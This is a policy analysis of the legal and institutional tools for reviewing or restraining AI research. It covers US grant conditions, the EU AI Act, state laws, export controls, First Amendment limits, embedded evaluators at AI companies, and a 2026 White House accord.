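The United States enforces most of its research review through public funding. The main sanction in the July 2026 biology policy is the loss of grants, which hardly threatens an AI developer that pays for its research from sales and investment. The policy counts companies as research institutions, so a drug company with a federal life-sciences grant must comply, but covering all privately funded work would require further legislation.

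The government could use its purchases to gain some leverage over AI developers. The biology policy's conditions are written into research contracts as well as grants, and agencies could similarly refuse to buy models from a developer that does not submit its research plans for review. A developer with enough private customers could give up government sales instead.

US law already requires private laboratories to get permission for a few experiments. Under the select agent regulations, which the 2026 policy leaves in force, anyone who keeps plague bacteria must register with the government, regardless of who funds the work. Section 73.13 of the health department's rules also requires government approval before anyone deliberately makes a select agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could compromise control of the disease.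 The rule works because the laboratory needs a particular germ, and keeping it without registration is a crime. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large stock of specialised chips, but no federal law requires a company to get permission before training a model on them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whatever its source of funds. Article 51 presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Under Article 55, the provider must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can require a provider to restrict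 or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two exemptions keep most research outside the Act. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore train a model to find software flaws, use it only in its own laboratory and never come under the Act. An accidental escape like the July attack on Hugging Face would probably not count as real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose.

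Article 55 narrows the gap for models that reach the market, since it requires providers to assess and manage risks that include those stemming from development. But a provider can start training without anyone's approval. A cheaper training method would also fall outside the Act until somebody used it to train a model for sale.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover models they use internally, and they must regularly send the state a summary of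 their catastrophic risk assessments. Because it covers internal use, the law reaches further into research than the European rules do.

Under SB 53, the developer decides what is too dangerous. Once the developer has published a framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A company that promised to halt training at a certain capability and carried on could face a penalty, but one that promised nothing specific would have little to violate. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

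New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure instead. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a developer has ignored its own rules, but stopping an experiment that the auditor objects to requires a separate legal power.

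### Export controls

Export controls can stop a transfer before it happens, and violations can lead to prison. US controls also apply inside the country, because they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. An AI laboratory could therefore need licences to share controlled technology with its own foreign staff.

The main exemption is for fundamental research, which section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily share broadly and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The regulations do not cover technology that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. This protects universities, but a control on dangerous findings would need to do the reverse. A team can post its training method for the whole world without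 a licence, while a company that keeps its method secret may need one to share it with a single foreign partner.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have limited where companies could send finished models but not which models they could train in the United States.

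### Limits on restraining publication

If the US government wanted to review AI papers before publication, it would have to contend with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* shows that a court may block an article from being published if the feared harm is extreme enough, but no higher court ruled on the injunction. A later dispute about encryption better indicates how a permanent review system would fare.

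In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and the trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech imposed before publication. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The judges objected that officials at the Commerce Department, which had by then taken over the licensing, had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

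The ruling never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the litigation ended in 2003 without a new decision on the question. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

The Bernstein panel applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that test, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court promptly to keep a restriction in place, and prove its case there. A compulsory review of AI manuscripts could be designed to meet these conditions. But a deadline that holds only "to the extent practicable", like the one for the DGOF review body, would probably fail the test if applied to papers.

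Model weights may get less protection than papers. The panel stressed that not all software is expressive, and reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. A law limiting training runs would be even easier to defend, because it would regulate what developers do and leave them free to publish their ideas. A government that wants to restrain AI research therefore has a legal reason to act before the work starts.

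### Inside boards, paid boards and public bodies

A law restricting AI research would need someone to judge the research. A board inside the institution can see a project early and understand it well, but its members work for an employer that may gain if the project goes ahead. The Common Rule partly offsets this conflict of interest by requiring an outside member and barring the institution's officials from approving a project the board has rejected. An AI company could adopt both rules voluntarily, but it could also repeal them.

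A paid outside board has no stake in a particular project, but like a commercial IRB, it wants to keep the developer as a customer. A public body does not depend on the developer's fees and can have legal powers. But it may lack people who understand the newest models, and it answers to politicians who may want the industry to grow. It may also lack a veto, as with the federal body for DGOF research, which can only advise.

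Blocking a project also takes better evidence than criticising one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. An evaluator can publish a doubtful result and describe the doubt, but an official who blocks a project because of that result has to defend the decision.

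### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

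Accenture's position resembles that of a commercial IRB, with an additional business tie. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's criteria also call for financial and operational independence. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the partnership still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

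METR is in a stronger position because it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. By mid-October six of its staff had computers, office space and internal access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding architecture matters for research review because a new architecture may itself be the capability result that reviewers most need to examine.

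Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. METR has similar access, but it works at Anthropic by agreement with the company, and if it finds an unsafe practice, it can only tell the public. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice.

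Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks over publication terms, who said that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval of whole reports but normally redacted confidential information. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, which would protect trade secrets but might discourage staff from speaking frankly.

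In a report published on 5 November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. He also said that the assessment had begun well before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it.

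His reason is plausible, because a list of what makes AI research faster is a capability result, though he acknowledged that the list is also commercially valuable. METR saw the evidence and described the kinds of material it had to leave out, so readers don't have to rely on the company alone for the conclusions.

Public criticism can also change what a company claims. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. But prompting a company to correct a report does not give a reviewer the power to refuse the research it describes.

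OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC. It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator little. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who take the same concern to a private evaluator.

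### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits their companies to internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

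The accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires, so a firm could assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

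The board committee comes closest to having the power to refuse a project. It receives the auditors' reports and must make sure the company fixes the problems they identify, so it could presumably insist that work stop until they are fixed. But its task is to make sure the controls work, so it would have nothing to correct if a dangerous project had working controls.

| Reviewer | Who selects it | Can it stop a project? | What can it publish? |
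|---|---|---|---|
| University IRB | The university | Yes | No general duty to publish |
| Commercial IRB | The sponsor or institution | Yes | No general duty to publish |
| Federal DGOF review body | Federal funding agencies | No, it advises the funder | An annual report |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement | No | Its findings, with redactions |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | No | The accord sets no common rule |
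| Board committee under the accord | The company | Possibly, to get a problem fixed | The accord sets no common rule |

At a meeting on 3 December, two months after the signing, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Anthropic had already given evaluators access, but the system the accord describes was not yet in place across the six companies.

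Existing law may make such promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, has opened an investigation into several AI developers. It might be able to act against a company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one. As with California's frameworks, though, this would punish broken promises without stopping companies from making weaker ones.

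### Capture, flight and entrenchment

Critics fear capture, in which reviewers come to serve the developers they are supposed to check. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that offends them may lose the access its work depends on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay evaluators and how they would support themselves. If companies paid into a common fund and a third party assigned the evaluators, the evaluators would depend less on any one developer. A public body could also be captured, since its staff might come from the industry and hope to return to it. The right to publish gives outsiders a chance to notice capture, provided the redactions leave enough detail for them to judge the work.

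Strict rules might also drive researchers and companies abroad. In the 1990s, American software firms similarly complained that encryption controls let foreign competitors sell products that they could not. The EU partly avoids this problem by applying its rules according to where a company sells a model, so a developer that still wants European customers gains nothing by moving. The rules do not cover a laboratory that moves elsewhere and keeps its model for internal use. The risk of driving developers away depends on how burdensome a rule is. A duty to report incidents is unlikely to make anyone leave, but a ban on a profitable line of research might.

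Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. The accord gives some support to this concern, since its signatories will meet to develop standards that may later become law. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were already unhappy in August that the government was keeping its framework for frontier models private after meeting with the leading companies.

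SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties, and Desai likewise wants the demands on a developer to match the risk. But revenue is a poor measure of what a research project might reveal. A team with a cheaper training method could have no revenue, and a rule strict enough to cover it would also apply to thousands of harmless start-ups. Public funding for the reviews would reduce the burden on these companies, but small firms would still have to wait for a decision, while larger ones could work on something else.
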